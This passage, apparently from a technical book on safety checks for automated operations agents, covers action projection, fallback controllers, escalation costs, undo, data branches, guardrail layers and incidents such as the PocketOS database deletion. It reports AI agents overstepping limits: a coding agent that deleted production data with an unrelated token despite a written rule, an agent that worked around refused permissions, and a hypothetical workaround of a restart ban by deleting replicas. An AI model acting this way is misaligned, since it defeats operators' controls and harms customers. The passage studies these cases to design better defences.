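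Repairs are much rarer than hourly capacity readings. By the same formula, a budget of one failed repair in 1,000 would need at least 999 past repairs. A team that makes 20 repairs a month would take more than four years to collect that many, and by then many of the services in the early records would have changed.

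## What happens when an action is refused

Some checks can only run after the policy has chosen an action. A language model agent finishes writing a command before any program can check it, and an approval can expire between proposal and execution. When one of these checks fails, the system refuses the action, but the fault that prompted the action is still there, so the operator has to decide in advance what happens next.

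| Response | What it needs | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest allowed action | A meaningful distance between actions | Part of a change is worse than none |
| Fallback controller | A simple policy that can recover from whatever state it inherits | It breaks the same rules, or the system is already overloaded |
| Waiting | A fault that stays small or clears by itself | Losses grow every minute |
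| Escalation | A person who answers in time and can judge the request | Nobody answers, or somebody approves without looking |
| Undo | A saved state and the means to restore it | Restoring it erases later work, or the effect has left the system |

The policy can also propose a different action. Dutta and colleagues' cyber-defence agent did this when the solver found no valid way to carry out an instruction. This is harder to control when an agent writes its own commands. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, one interviewee refused several permission requests and the agent carried on with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the intended limit.

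In the shop, an agent that is not allowed to restart the payments service could delete the service's replicas instead. Kubernetes would then recreate them, effectively restarting the service. A check therefore has to compare each command's effect and target with the rules, however the command is worded. It also helps to count refusals and send the incident to an engineer after, say, the second one.

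### The nearest allowed action

Projection replaces a refused action x with the closest allowed one, which is the a in the allowed set A that minimises |a − x|. Suppose a search service runs on 30 servers, traffic falls, and the policy's output is to remove 8 of them, but the operator allows at most 3 removals at a time. The system removes 3, because that is the allowed number closest to 8. If the service must also keep at least 28 servers, the most the system can remove is 2, so it removes 2.

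The cap also needs a time period. Without the 28-server minimum, a policy that decides every minute would request the remaining 5 removals, then the last 2, and all 8 servers would be removed after three decisions.

When an action involves two quantities, the nearest permitted action may surprise the operator. Suppose the policy outputs an action that removes 8 servers from search and 4 from product recommendations, and the cap of 3 applies to the total. Removing 3 from search and none from recommendations has a squared distance of 5² + 4² = 41. Removing 2 and 1, which keeps the original proportions, has a squared distance of 6² + 3² = 45. Ordinary projection therefore takes all three servers from search. An operator who wants both services to share the reduction has to define distance differently.

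Projection works here because removing 3 servers achieves part of what removing 8 would. Some changes have no useful smaller version. If the policy's action is to move all eight servers of a database to another site, moving only three could make the database slower than before, because its queries would have to travel between the sites.

Restart and rollback have no natural distance between them. If a programmer numbered the shop's actions 1 for restart, 2 for rollback, 3 for scale-down, 4 for wait and 5 for escalate, rollback would be "nearest" to restart, but a different numbering could make another action nearest. For actions like these, it makes more sense to take the permitted action with the highest expected reward, as a mask does.

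Even the next action in the policy's ranking can be a poor substitute for the refused one. If F₁ blocks a restart of search at 12:10, the next action may be a rollback, which interrupts search without fixing the hang if the latest release didn't cause it. The system should run a substitute only if it has a higher expected reward than escalating. It should also record both the requested action and the executed one. Otherwise, training could credit the policy for an action that never ran, as may have happened in the building experiment.

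### Handing control to a known-safe policy

A fallback controller is a simple policy that takes over when the learned one reaches a dangerous state. Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues described an early example in *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (2019). They trained a load balancer, a program that decides which server handles each request, while it was running in a simulated system of ten servers. They wanted a policy that could adapt to new conditions without overwhelming the servers while it learned.

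The policy observes the length of each server's queue. It chooses a server and a timeout, after which the load balancer sends a copy of the request to another server. Copies reduce delays when the servers are fairly idle, but under heavy load they add work that the servers can't finish. If requests arrive faster than the servers can process them, the queues grow without limit.

Before each decision, a program checks the longest queue. If that queue holds no more than 100 requests, the policy decides. If it holds more, a fixed rule sends each request to the shortest queue instead. This rule may be slower than a well-trained policy, but it eventually drains the queues as long as the servers can handle the total load.

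Without changes, the policy could learn to rely on the fallback. Training minimises the number of unfinished requests, summed over time. Suppose an untrained policy leaves 400 requests unfinished on average, while the fallback leaves 250. The policy can then improve fastest by filling a queue past 100 and letting the fallback take over. Mao and colleagues prevent this by adding a penalty β for every unit of time the fallback is active. In this example, any β above 150 makes relying on the fallback worse than the untrained policy, so the policy has to improve by other means. They also prove that if the best possible policy never enters an unsafe state, a large enough penalty for unsafe states doesn't change which policy is best.

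Nekoei and colleagues found the opposite for their village power supply, where a penalty for shield interventions made the policy too cautious. This is probably because their shield replaces individual commands and doesn't run the system for long periods, so the policy had less to gain from triggering it.

The learner receives the penalty while the fallback is in control, but it discards the fallback's decisions because standard policy gradient methods can learn without bias only from actions the policy chose itself. When a previously stable policy triggers the fallback several times in quick succession, the program treats this as a sign that conditions have changed. It makes the policy's choices more random so that the policy tries alternatives, then slowly reduces the randomness.

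The test changed the workload three times without warning. It first raised the share of small requests, then doubled the number of requests, then reshuffled the servers' speeds. Each time, the old policy quickly pushed a queue past 100 and the fallback took over. The longest queue stayed below 300 and response times below 100 milliseconds, and the policy adapted. Without the fallback, the system collapsed under the same changes. An operator who copies this design should set the threshold well below the real limit, since the queues reached almost three times the threshold before they shrank.

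Load balancing suits this method unusually well. The policy makes many decisions per second, so it learns quickly, and the effects of a bad decision fade as the queues drain. Repairs are rare, so the policy would learn from them more slowly, and a bad repair can cause lasting damage, such as corrupted transactions.

The fallback also has to obey the operational rules. A repair policy could fall back on a runbook, but in the payment incident of Dai and colleagues, the runbook specified the same risky restart that the learned policy chose. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (Erman, Francini and Papadis, 2026) lists a fallback mode that "quietly relaxes policy enforcement" among the failures that can leave a service looking healthy while it behaves unsafely. The shop should therefore send the fallback's actions through F₁, F₂ and F₃ as well.

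### When waiting does harm

Doing nothing seems safe because it can't break a rule about disruptive actions. Suppose the shop takes 40 orders a minute, and at 11:00 on a Tuesday the payments service starts rejecting half of them. F₁ forbids a restart during business hours and F₂ forbids any change to payments without approval, so the policy may only wait or escalate.

Suppose an engineer answers after 10 minutes and needs another 30 to repair the fault without a restart. A restart stops all payments for two minutes and works 80% of the time. If it fails, payments stay down for another 30 minutes.

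| Response | Expected orders lost |
|---|---|
| Wait until 18:00 | 8,400, with the fault still there |
| Escalate, and the engineer repairs the fault without a restart | 800 |
| Escalate, and the engineer approves a restart | 520 |
| Restart immediately without approval | 320 |

Waiting loses 20 orders a minute for seven hours. It doesn't lead to a repair, because F₂ still applies after F₁ expires at 18:00. A restart loses 2 × 40 = 80 orders while payments are down, plus an expected 0.2 × 30 × 40 = 240 from the chance that it fails. Asking first adds 10 × 20 = 200 to the loss. The engineer also has to authorise an emergency override of F₁, since approval under F₂ alone wouldn't permit the restart.

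On these figures, restarting without approval loses the fewest orders, and requiring approval loses 200 more. But the engineer might notice that a restart would corrupt transactions in progress. If repairing the damage would cost as much as losing 5,000 orders, and the engineer always notices the problem, asking is worthwhile when the chance of corruption exceeds 4%. If the engineer notices only half the time, the chance has to exceed 8%.

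Escalation does not help until somebody answers. If the engineer on call is asleep or dealing with another outage and takes an hour to respond, the shop loses 1,200 orders before anyone starts the repair. An escalation therefore needs a time limit, after which the system contacts someone else.

Waiting is the better choice when the fault does little damage and may clear by itself. If the program that compiles the accountants' reports hangs and nobody needs a report until Friday, the policy can safely check again in an hour. The operator should limit how long the policy may wait, based on how much damage the fault does per minute.

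### A data-pipeline agent that must not ignore critical faults

Benzon built this preference for escalation over inaction into an agent that repairs data jobs. When a job fails on AWS, the agent collects the error logs and the current structure of the data. Fixed rules classify the failure and assess its risk. A learned policy then picks one of six actions: retry the job, convert the data to the expected format, roll back, quarantine, escalate, or only log the fault. The policy is a table with one value for each action in each state, so an engineer can look up why the policy chose an action. The policy treats each incident as a single decision.

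A safety override checks the policy's choice of action. If the fault is critical and the policy chose a passive response such as logging, the override escalates the fault instead. It also sends high-risk and unknown cases to people. Because the override is outside the policy, retraining the policy can't remove it.

A permitted repair may still be unavailable. In one demonstration, the agent was 90% confident that a job had failed because of an incompatible date format, and the policy chose to convert the data. The fault wasn't critical, so the override did nothing. But automatic conversion wasn't available for this case, so the program that carries out repairs recorded the proposal, reported that no repair had run, and sent the incident for manual review. A system that recorded only the policy's decision could have counted this as a repair.

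Benzon tested the agent on synthetic incidents with 30 random seeds. The agent resolved 74.63% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of ±1.51 percentage points, and avoided escalation in 88.63%, so in at least 14% of incidents it neither fixed the fault nor escalated it. An operator who looked only at the non-escalation rate would count those cases in the agent's favour. The recovery runs that produced the 74.63% figure didn't apply the override, so that figure isn't the guarded agent's success rate.

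In separate comparisons, enabling the override lowered the non-escalation rate by about 15 percentage points. Benzon considers this drop intentional and argues that non-escalation alone is the wrong measure of success.

The learned policy had the same success rate as an equivalent hand-written one, with an interval of ±0.19 percentage points around the difference of zero, so learning had no measurable benefit. The choice of action did matter, since the hand-written policy beat random choice by 15.63 points. With so few states and actions, an engineer can write a good policy by hand. Benzon expects learning to become more useful when incident records are richer and the best action depends more on context.

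The override depends on fixed rules that recognise critical faults, and it can't escalate a critical fault that the detector doesn't report. On the detection benchmark, everything the detector flagged was a real anomaly, but it missed 20% of the anomalies.

Successful repairs took 5.24 minutes on average, which Benzon compares with a manual baseline of 60 hours to get a 99.85% reduction. The baseline is an unmeasured assumption about queues, investigation and approvals, and the 5.24-minute average leaves out every incident that the agent failed to resolve. The experiment shows that the design can work on known kinds of failure, but its results can't be used to predict the time saved in production.

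### Too many requests for approval

Each escalation uses some of a person's attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term oversight saturation for the point at which agents act faster than people can review them. Reviewers start to trust the automated output too much, or approve out of habit, and this can continue for a long time before a harmful action gets through.

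In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 open-source reviewers of code written by AI agents, who wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate for this code rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

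The agents' code may have improved, which would make approving more of it reasonable. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality and say they can't establish why approval rates rose. They lean towards habit as the explanation because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The median response time also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because requests spent longer in a queue. If the shop's engineers slowed down like that, escalation would take far longer than the 10 minutes assumed for the payments fault.

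Prompts fail even without months of repetition. In the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants in the human-in-the-loop condition approved 96 of 238 prompts (40.3%) for actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31, for example by showing a short command whose effects depended on code hidden in a script.

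*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire and concludes that, past a certain point, more oversight makes a system less safe. As an invented example, suppose the shop's agents propose 100 actions in a shift, 6 of them harmful. If the engineer reviews the 20 riskiest, which include 4 harmful ones, and stops 90% of those 4, then 0.4 harmful actions pass review and 2 run unreviewed, for a total of 2.4. If the engineer has to review all 100, tires and stops only 40% of the harmful ones, 3.6 get through.

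The shop can reduce the load on engineers by sending one request per incident. If the payments service fails, services that depend on it may raise alarms too, and the engineer doesn't need a separate request for each. The learned gate of Dai and colleagues also helps by escalating less when engineers are busy. For reviewers who handle many requests, Yu and colleagues suggest rotating the work and having someone else inspect long runs of approvals.

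The content of the request also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) found that most of the reduction in unsafe approvals came from simply showing reviewers the evidence. Combining the evidence into a statement of the likely consequence was associated with a further but uncertain reduction. A confident but wrong summary could also mislead the reviewer, so each claim should link to its evidence. According to the study, blanket rejection should not count as a success because it also blocks necessary repairs.

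For the payments fault, a useful request would state that half of payments have failed since 11:00, that the shop is losing 20 orders a minute, and that the policy's proposed action is to restart the service. It would list the two rules that block the restart and the number of transactions in progress. It should also show whether anyone can undo the restart.

### Repairs that must not make things worse

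An agent that can undo its actions can try a repair and reverse it if it fails. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of language model agents that detect, diagnose and repair faults in cloud services. The agents' safety condition is that a repair must not leave the system worse than it was when they first detected the fault.

To check this, STRATUS calculates a severity score:

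μ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × violated service-level agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

With weights of 1, 3 and 5, four alerts, one violated agreement and one unhealthy machine score 12. A complete crash has infinite severity. Each repair then follows four steps:

1. Record the current state and its severity.
2. Run the repair, which may contain up to 20 commands.
3. Calculate the severity again.
4. Keep the change if severity is the same or lower. Otherwise, restore the recorded state.

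STRATUS stores each change on a stack and undoes the latest one first. Kubernetes makes this easier because operators describe the state they want and Kubernetes works to maintain it, so reapplying an earlier description can often undo a change. STRATUS rejects or replaces actions it can't reverse. It rejects deleting a whole namespace (a named group of services and their settings), and when an agent tries to delete a file, it moves the file to a backup volume instead. Only one agent may make changes at a time, because otherwise undoing one agent's repair could also remove another's.

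The condition compares severity only at the start and end of a repair. In one of the paper's examples, the agent stops every replica of a service, installs a corrected version and starts three replicas again. Severity rises from 15 to 22 and then falls to 11, so STRATUS keeps the change. The other agents never see the severity of 22, but customers experience the outage. If the service handled payments and the repair ran at noon, no sale could go through until the replicas restarted, and undoing the repair later wouldn't recover those orders. The condition therefore can't replace F₁ or F₂.

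Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on repair problems from two benchmarks that inject faults into test applications. The table gives success rates with GPT-4o, a language model from 2024.

| | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Retry with undo | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retry without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |

On AIOpsLab, undo raised the number of problems STRATUS solved from three to nine. Without undo, each new attempt started from the state the last failed attempt had left. But the benchmark's own agent solved six problems without undo, so some of the gain may come from correcting damage that STRATUS was particularly prone to cause.

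On ITBench, undo made no difference. In eight problems, restarting the affected programs removed the artificial fault, because the fault injector didn't recognise the new copies. Restarting wouldn't fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting. Chen and colleagues warn that without undo, the agents' changes could still leave damage that triggers no alert. The severity score would also miss this damage, so STRATUS could keep a repair that causes it.

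Retrying takes time. STRATUS took an average of 812 seconds on each AIOpsLab problem, compared with 223 for the benchmark's agent. In the payments example, about 270 orders would be lost in 812 seconds, even if no attempt made the fault worse.

### What undo cannot restore

The STRATUS guarantee assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for this. The system must have saved the earlier state in full, the agent must have the authority to restore it without someone else's help, and the change must not have been seen or acted on by anyone outside.

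Their experiments show that restoring an earlier state can do damage. In one test, an agent edited a file and someone else changed another paragraph. Restoring the original file erased the other person's change in all four versions of the test, while a merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved that change. When both edits were on the same line, the merge changed nothing and left the conflict to be resolved later. In another test, an agent created a database table, someone added a row, and undoing the agent's action deleted the table along with the new row. The database looked exactly as it had at the start, so a simple check would have counted the undo as successful.

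A safer undo command restores the earlier value only if the current value is still the one the agent wrote. Suppose the shop's agent raises the memory limit for search from 4 to 6 gigabytes, and an engineer later sets it to 8. The undo command should leave the limit at 8 because it is no longer 6. Waghmare and Sufi tested this kind of conditional update on a database, and it preserved the later value. They didn't test two simultaneous changes.

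Some actions can't be undone. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) lists sending an email, posting in a public channel and deleting a file from a remote store that the agent's system doesn't control. *Task-State Governance* (2026) adds deleting account archives and completing financial settlements. People who read a public post still know what it said after it is deleted. Even a restart is partly irreversible, because it clears the program's memory.

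A later action can sometimes compensate for the first, such as a refund for a wrong charge or a correction after a mistaken email, but the customer has still had to deal with the mistake. Few agents can reliably take such compensating actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, calls rollback the rarest capability it found and says reversing effects outside the agent's own system is even rarer.

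An operator can't just copy a list of which actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools and classed 115 as irreversible. One of them then reviewed a sample with AI assistance and agreed with only 75 of 148 labels. Where the reviewer disagreed, the new rating was usually less reversible. Reversibility also depends largely on the local setup. For example, the shop can undo a change to its orders database only if it saved the old values first. If it is unclear whether an action is reversible, the policy should treat it as irreversible and require approval.

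### Keeping writes on a separate branch

Data jobs may be able to avoid undo by keeping a repair out of production until it has passed its checks. Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse*, do this with data branches. A branch starts as a snapshot of the production data. The agent's changes go to the branch, and everyone else continues to use the main version. The system stores only what changes, so it can branch hundreds of tables without copying them.

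Suppose a job updates the shop's sales table but fails before it updates the refunds table. Without a branch, the accountants' report would combine new sales with old refunds. If the job runs on a branch, the main version stays unchanged until the job succeeds and publishes both tables together.

In the proposed repair process, an engineer writes a verifier, a program that defines the minimum conditions for an acceptable result. The agent works on a branch until it has a candidate repair. The verifier checks it, and an engineer reviews it before merging the branch into the main version. For the shop, the verifier might check that no order appears twice and that the day's total matches the payment records.

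Tagliabue and colleagues work mostly at Bauplan, the company that sells this system. They argue for the design but don't measure how often it prevents damage. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar preview product from Databricks that tests fixes on cloned data and applies them after a user approves. This description relies on Databricks' announcement.

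A branch protects only what is on it. If a job emails customers while it runs, the emails go out whether or not anyone merges the result. Bauplan limits this risk by running each function without internet access. A branch of the sales data also doesn't help with a hung payments service, because restarting the service affects customers immediately. The main version can change while the agent works, so the verifier should run again on the combined data just before the merge.

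## Enforcing the rules outside the policy

A check protects the shop only if every action has to pass through it. Suppose a mask stops the repair policy from restarting the payments service, but the policy's account is allowed to send any command to Kubernetes. An engineer's script, a second agent or a new version of the policy without the mask could still use that account to restart the service.

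An operator can put a rule in four places:

- the policy's prompt or reward, as a written instruction or a penalty
- the policy's own code, such as an action mask
- a guardrail layer, which is code outside the policy that checks each proposed action before it runs
- the permissions of the target system, such as Kubernetes or a database, which determine what each account may do there

| Does the rule still hold if… | Prompt or reward | Policy's own code | Guardrail layer | Target's permissions |
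|---|---|---|---|---|
| the policy prefers a forbidden action? | Not reliably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| an update replaces the policy and its code? | Not reliably | No | Yes | Yes |
| an agent reaches the target by another route? | Not reliably | No | No | Yes |
| an engineer or a second agent makes the same mistake? | No | No | Only for requests sent through it | Yes, if their accounts have the same limits |
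| the policy's account has too many permissions? | Not reliably | Only on its own route | Only on its own route | No |

Permissions withstand the most failures, but they usually specify only which account may perform which operation on which resource. A permission can keep the policy away from payments, as F₂ requires, but it usually can't check the time for F₁ or count recent restarts for F₃. The shop can enforce all three rules by giving only the guardrail layer's account permission to restart services. The policy then has no working credentials for Kubernetes and has to send its proposals to the layer. A prompt that explains the rules is still useful, because an agent that follows it wastes less time on proposals the layer will refuse.

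### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental companies. A coding agent deleted its production database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The agent was built into the code editor Cursor and ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published the next day, gives the founder's account.

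In Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into credentials that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS. It used a token, a string that serves as a password for programs, from a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he had no warning it could also delete volumes. One request deleted the production database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds. The newest backup he could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at the counters of rental companies that had no record of their bookings.

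The agent's written instructions included a rule against this kind of action. The rule, quoted in Crane's post, prohibits destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asks for them. Git tracks versions of code, but the agent made the deletion through a web request to Railway. A person would probably apply the rule to databases too, though it doesn't mention them.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken. Press reports called this a confession. A language model writes such an explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. Crane's main conclusion, that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing," doesn't depend on the agent's explanation.

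In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account, which differs from Crane's on two points. Crane wrote that every Railway token effectively had full access. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, limited to a workspace, a project or one environment within a project, but concedes that Railway made the broadest kind the easiest to create. He also reports that Railway recovered all the data. It keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and the agent's request had only made the customer's backups look unavailable.

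Early coverage therefore overstates the permanent loss. Techzine, for example, reported that PocketOS couldn't fully recover its recent data. A later legal analysis on Mondaq notes that the data was recovered after an outage of more than 30 hours. It blames four governance failures: an overly powerful token, no confirmation step, backups kept beside the data, and no human approval for irreversible commands. It also calls the deletion request unauthenticated, which contradicts both Crane and Abdelwahab. Railway's software accepted the request because it carried a valid token.

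Before the incident, a volume deleted through Railway's dashboard remained recoverable for 48 hours, but a deletion through the programming interface (API) took effect immediately. Another customer had run into this difference less than two weeks earlier, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that API deletions were immediate and permanent. On 1 May, Railway announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) that the 48-hour delay now covered the API too. Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups. Its automated reply in another support thread, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, describes the 48-hour delay and mentions a restoration link emailed to the customer.

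The delay works whichever route a request takes, but it protects only the data, so the application may still stop when its volume disappears. The delay can also run out over a weekend, since 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday is 64 hours.

Abdelwahab promised clearer choices when customers create tokens. As he describes them, workspace and project tokens are limited by where they work, and only the option for third-party apps adds permissions for particular operations. If PocketOS managed its domains in the production environment, a token limited to that environment might still have been able to delete the volume. Crane also asks for limits by operation, so that the token could have changed domains and nothing else.

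### Google's constraint-checking service

Google had similar accidents long before language model agents. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, a 2018 talk by Perot and Schulman, describes two of them. In one, an engineer tried to send a single rack of machines for disk erasure, but a faulty query sent every machine in Google's content delivery network, which stores copies of files close to users. Cleaning up took two days. In the other, a script for retiring old network switches began to match all the load balancers that handled incoming traffic, because the underlying data had changed. Luckily, the balancers kept working after the system had marked them as retired.

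The two accidents had different causes, but both went through the same machine-management automation. Google therefore put the checks in a central service, which it had started in 2009. Before acting, a program sends the service the proposed action and what it would affect. The service finds the constraints that apply, gathers the data they need and evaluates each one. If all of them pass, it records an approval. It returns yes or no with a reason.

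Perot and Schulman give five patterns for constraints:

- **Rate:** retire at most 1% of a data centre's load balancers per hour.
- **Concurrency:** reboot at most 5% of a data centre's content delivery machines at once.
- **Condition:** reboot a machine only if no virtual machines are running on it.
- **Service health:** don't disrupt Google Search if its on-call engineer has recently received an alert.
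- **Automatic braking:** stop upgrading network switches if recent upgrades have broken some.

In the load balancer accident, the 1% limit would have stretched the time needed to retire all the load balancers to about 100 hours, long enough for somebody to notice. Percentage limits work less well for small systems. If the shop runs four copies of search, 1% is less than one copy, so the rule either blocks every restart or has to round up to one copy, which is 25%.

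A checking service can't stop a program that bypasses it, so in Google's design the service issues a certificate with each approval, and the target system requires that certificate before it acts. If a faulty script sends a command straight to the target, the target rejects the command because it has no certificate. Engineers can override a constraint, for example to install an urgent security fix faster, but every override has a maximum duration and expires automatically. Perot and Schulman say the service prevented many outages, but they don't give a number.

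Google now applies the same principle to agents. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes how an agent drains a cell, which means stopping traffic to one group of machines. The agent must send a request to a separate control system rather than run a script itself. The control system verifies that the remaining machines have enough capacity and applies rate limits to all callers, human or not. A risk check also takes into account the time of day, current releases and open incidents, because a drain that is harmless at a quiet hour may be dangerous at a regional peak.

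Agents at Google have their own identities and receive permissions only when they need them, instead of using their developers' standing access. The tools they call must also offer a dry run, which predicts an action's effects without changing anything. Malhotra (2026), in *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, adds that the infrastructure should attach the agent's identity to each request. If the shop's agent could set this identity itself, it could send a request under the on-call engineer's name.

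### A second check inside the data centre

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a Google cooling controller whose instructions are checked both in the cloud and at the data centre. Every five minutes, a cloud program reads thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how possible settings would affect energy use, and the program discards settings it has low confidence in. It checks its choice against limits set by the data centre's operators, then sends it to the local control system, which checks it against its own limits before carrying it out.

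The second check still works if the cloud program has a bug or the connection corrupts an instruction. It helps less if both checks read the same faulty sensor. If the controller violates a limit anyway, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also turn the controller off at any time, and the building's older fixed rules take over without sudden changes.

Energy savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that keeping the controller within a narrow operating range for safety reduced the savings. They don't report how many instructions were refused, so the value of each check is unknown.

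Google and DeepMind later tested a reinforcement learning controller in two commercial facilities with Trane, a building-systems company. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13%. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the controller met its comfort limits about as often as Trane's existing one. The survey doesn't count the earlier data-centre controller as reinforcement learning, because no public primary source confirms that it was. The local check works the same way in either case, because it tests only the instruction, not how the program chose it.

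### Guardrails that hold for any program

Ding and Wang (2026) state exactly what the guardrail layer in *HELIOS* guarantees and sketch a proof. Every five minutes, HELIOS assigns each of 200 services to cloud machines from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. It can rent ordinary machines or spot machines, which are much cheaper but which the provider can take back at any time. About 30% of the services are premium, meaning their downtime is especially costly.

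A language model writes short Python programs that make these decisions. A simulator scores the programs, and the best one runs without the model. Asking the model about every decision would cost an estimated $500 to $1,000 a day, more than the machines themselves. Five guardrails surround whichever program is running:

- **Capacity:** a machine must have room for the service's current demand or its reservation, whichever is larger. The reservation is the level that past demand stayed below 99% of the time. Services still on their way to a machine count as already there.
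- **Premium isolation:** the layer removes spot machines from the options before the program ranks them for a premium service.
- **Migration cap:** at most 5% of services may move in one five-minute step, the most urgent first.
- **Minimum stay:** a service must spend six steps on a machine before the program may propose moving it, and a six-step cooldown follows each move.
- **Correction:** the layer drops an invalid proposal or replaces it with the nearest feasible one. If the program crashes, the layer treats this as no proposal.

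The contract guarantees four things about each step, whatever the program contains. No premium service goes onto a spot machine. At most 5% of services, rounded up, migrate. Every placement has enough reserved capacity when it happens. The control loop finishes the step.

The proof covers only the layer. The program can rank the options it receives, but it can't add back a spot machine that the layer has removed. The layer counts the migrations itself and cuts the list at the cap. It checks capacity before it offers an option, and it catches any error the program raises.

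This reasoning assumes that the program always returns an answer and can do nothing else. A program stuck in an endless loop raises no error, so the last guarantee also needs a time limit. A hostile program that shares memory with the layer might overwrite the migration counter, so the program should run in isolation.

The migration cap still allows substantial downtime. Five per cent of 200 services is 10 moves per step, or up to 120 an hour at 12 steps an hour. In the simulator, a service is down for two steps when it moves between providers, so at the full rate 20 services, a tenth of the total, would be down at any moment.

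One program kept trying to empty lightly used machines and made 4,142 of a possible 5,760 moves in two simulated days. Services were down or overloaded 7.5% of the time, and two steps of downtime per move would account for 7.2 percentage points of that. The cap on moves limited the damage, and the program was rejected for its poor score. To keep downtime from moves at or below 0.1%, an operator would have to allow only about one move an hour.

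Ding and Wang then increased the risk of losing spot machines and compared the best program with and without its guardrails. A violation is a five-minute step in which a service is down or its machine is overloaded.

| Interruption risk | Guarded: cost | Guarded: premium violations | Unguarded: cost | Unguarded: premium violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | $731 | 0.17% | $219 | 0.18% |
| 4 times normal | $691 | 0.17% | $146 | 0.16% |
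| 10 times normal | $1,412 | 0.17% | $825 | 97.68% |

At normal risk, the guardrails more than tripled the cost and hardly changed reliability, so an operator who tested only normal conditions might remove them. But at ten times that risk, premium services without guardrails were unavailable 97–98% of the time.

Even at ten times the normal risk, interruptions would stop a premium service only about 1% of the time, so they can't explain that figure alone. The rest probably comes from two parts of the published program that conflict once the guardrails are gone. One part ranks machines for a premium service using price but not interruption risk, because the layer had always excluded spot machines for these services. The other moves any service off a spot machine if the price plus a charge for risk exceeds the cheapest ordinary price, about $0.042 per processor-hour. At four times the normal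 risk, Azure's spot machines come to about $0.025, so nothing moves. At ten times, they come to about $0.054, so the program moves the premium service away, ranks a cheap spot machine first again, and repeats the cycle, adding downtime with each move.

The test therefore mainly shows that this program depended on its guardrails, just as a policy trained under a mask depends on the mask. A program developed without guardrails might have learned to keep premium services off risky machines. The test also removed all five guardrails at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

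The contract guarantees capacity only at placement, and demand can rise afterwards. A service that exceeds its reservation 1% of the time does so for about 14 minutes a day. If several services on one machine exceed their reservations at the same time, the machine overloads without breaking any guardrail. In a simulated Azure outage, premium violations rose from 0.168% to 0.252%. The contract also doesn't include time windows or approvals, so the shop would have to add F₁ and F₂ as further filters. All the results come from a simulator with fixed times for starting and moving services.

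### When the state changes after the check

A guardrail layer checks the state some time before the action takes effect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a large outage caused by such a gap. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Several copies of an automated program with no learned policy kept its network addresses up to date by applying a series of plans.

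1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then ran into unusual delays.
2. A second copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The delayed copy, still relying on its earlier check, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and all the addresses disappeared.

For almost three hours, customers in the region couldn't open new connections to DynamoDB. Knock-on failures lasted until the following afternoon. If the system had compared the two plans' versions in the same operation as the write, it would have stopped the old plan, however long the delay.

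Language model agents can leave longer gaps between reading a value and writing, because they may reason about the value and call other tools in between. *Mind the Gap* (2025) looks for pairs of tools where the second relies on something the first checked, then replaces each risky pair with one combined tool, so the agent has no time to reason between the two steps. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), this method, together with rewritten prompts and monitoring, reduced the share of runs with this kind of flaw from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks.

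Approvals can become outdated in the same way. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12 cases the approval had never covered the action that ran, and in five it stayed in effect after a change that should have cancelled it, such as an edit to the approved script.

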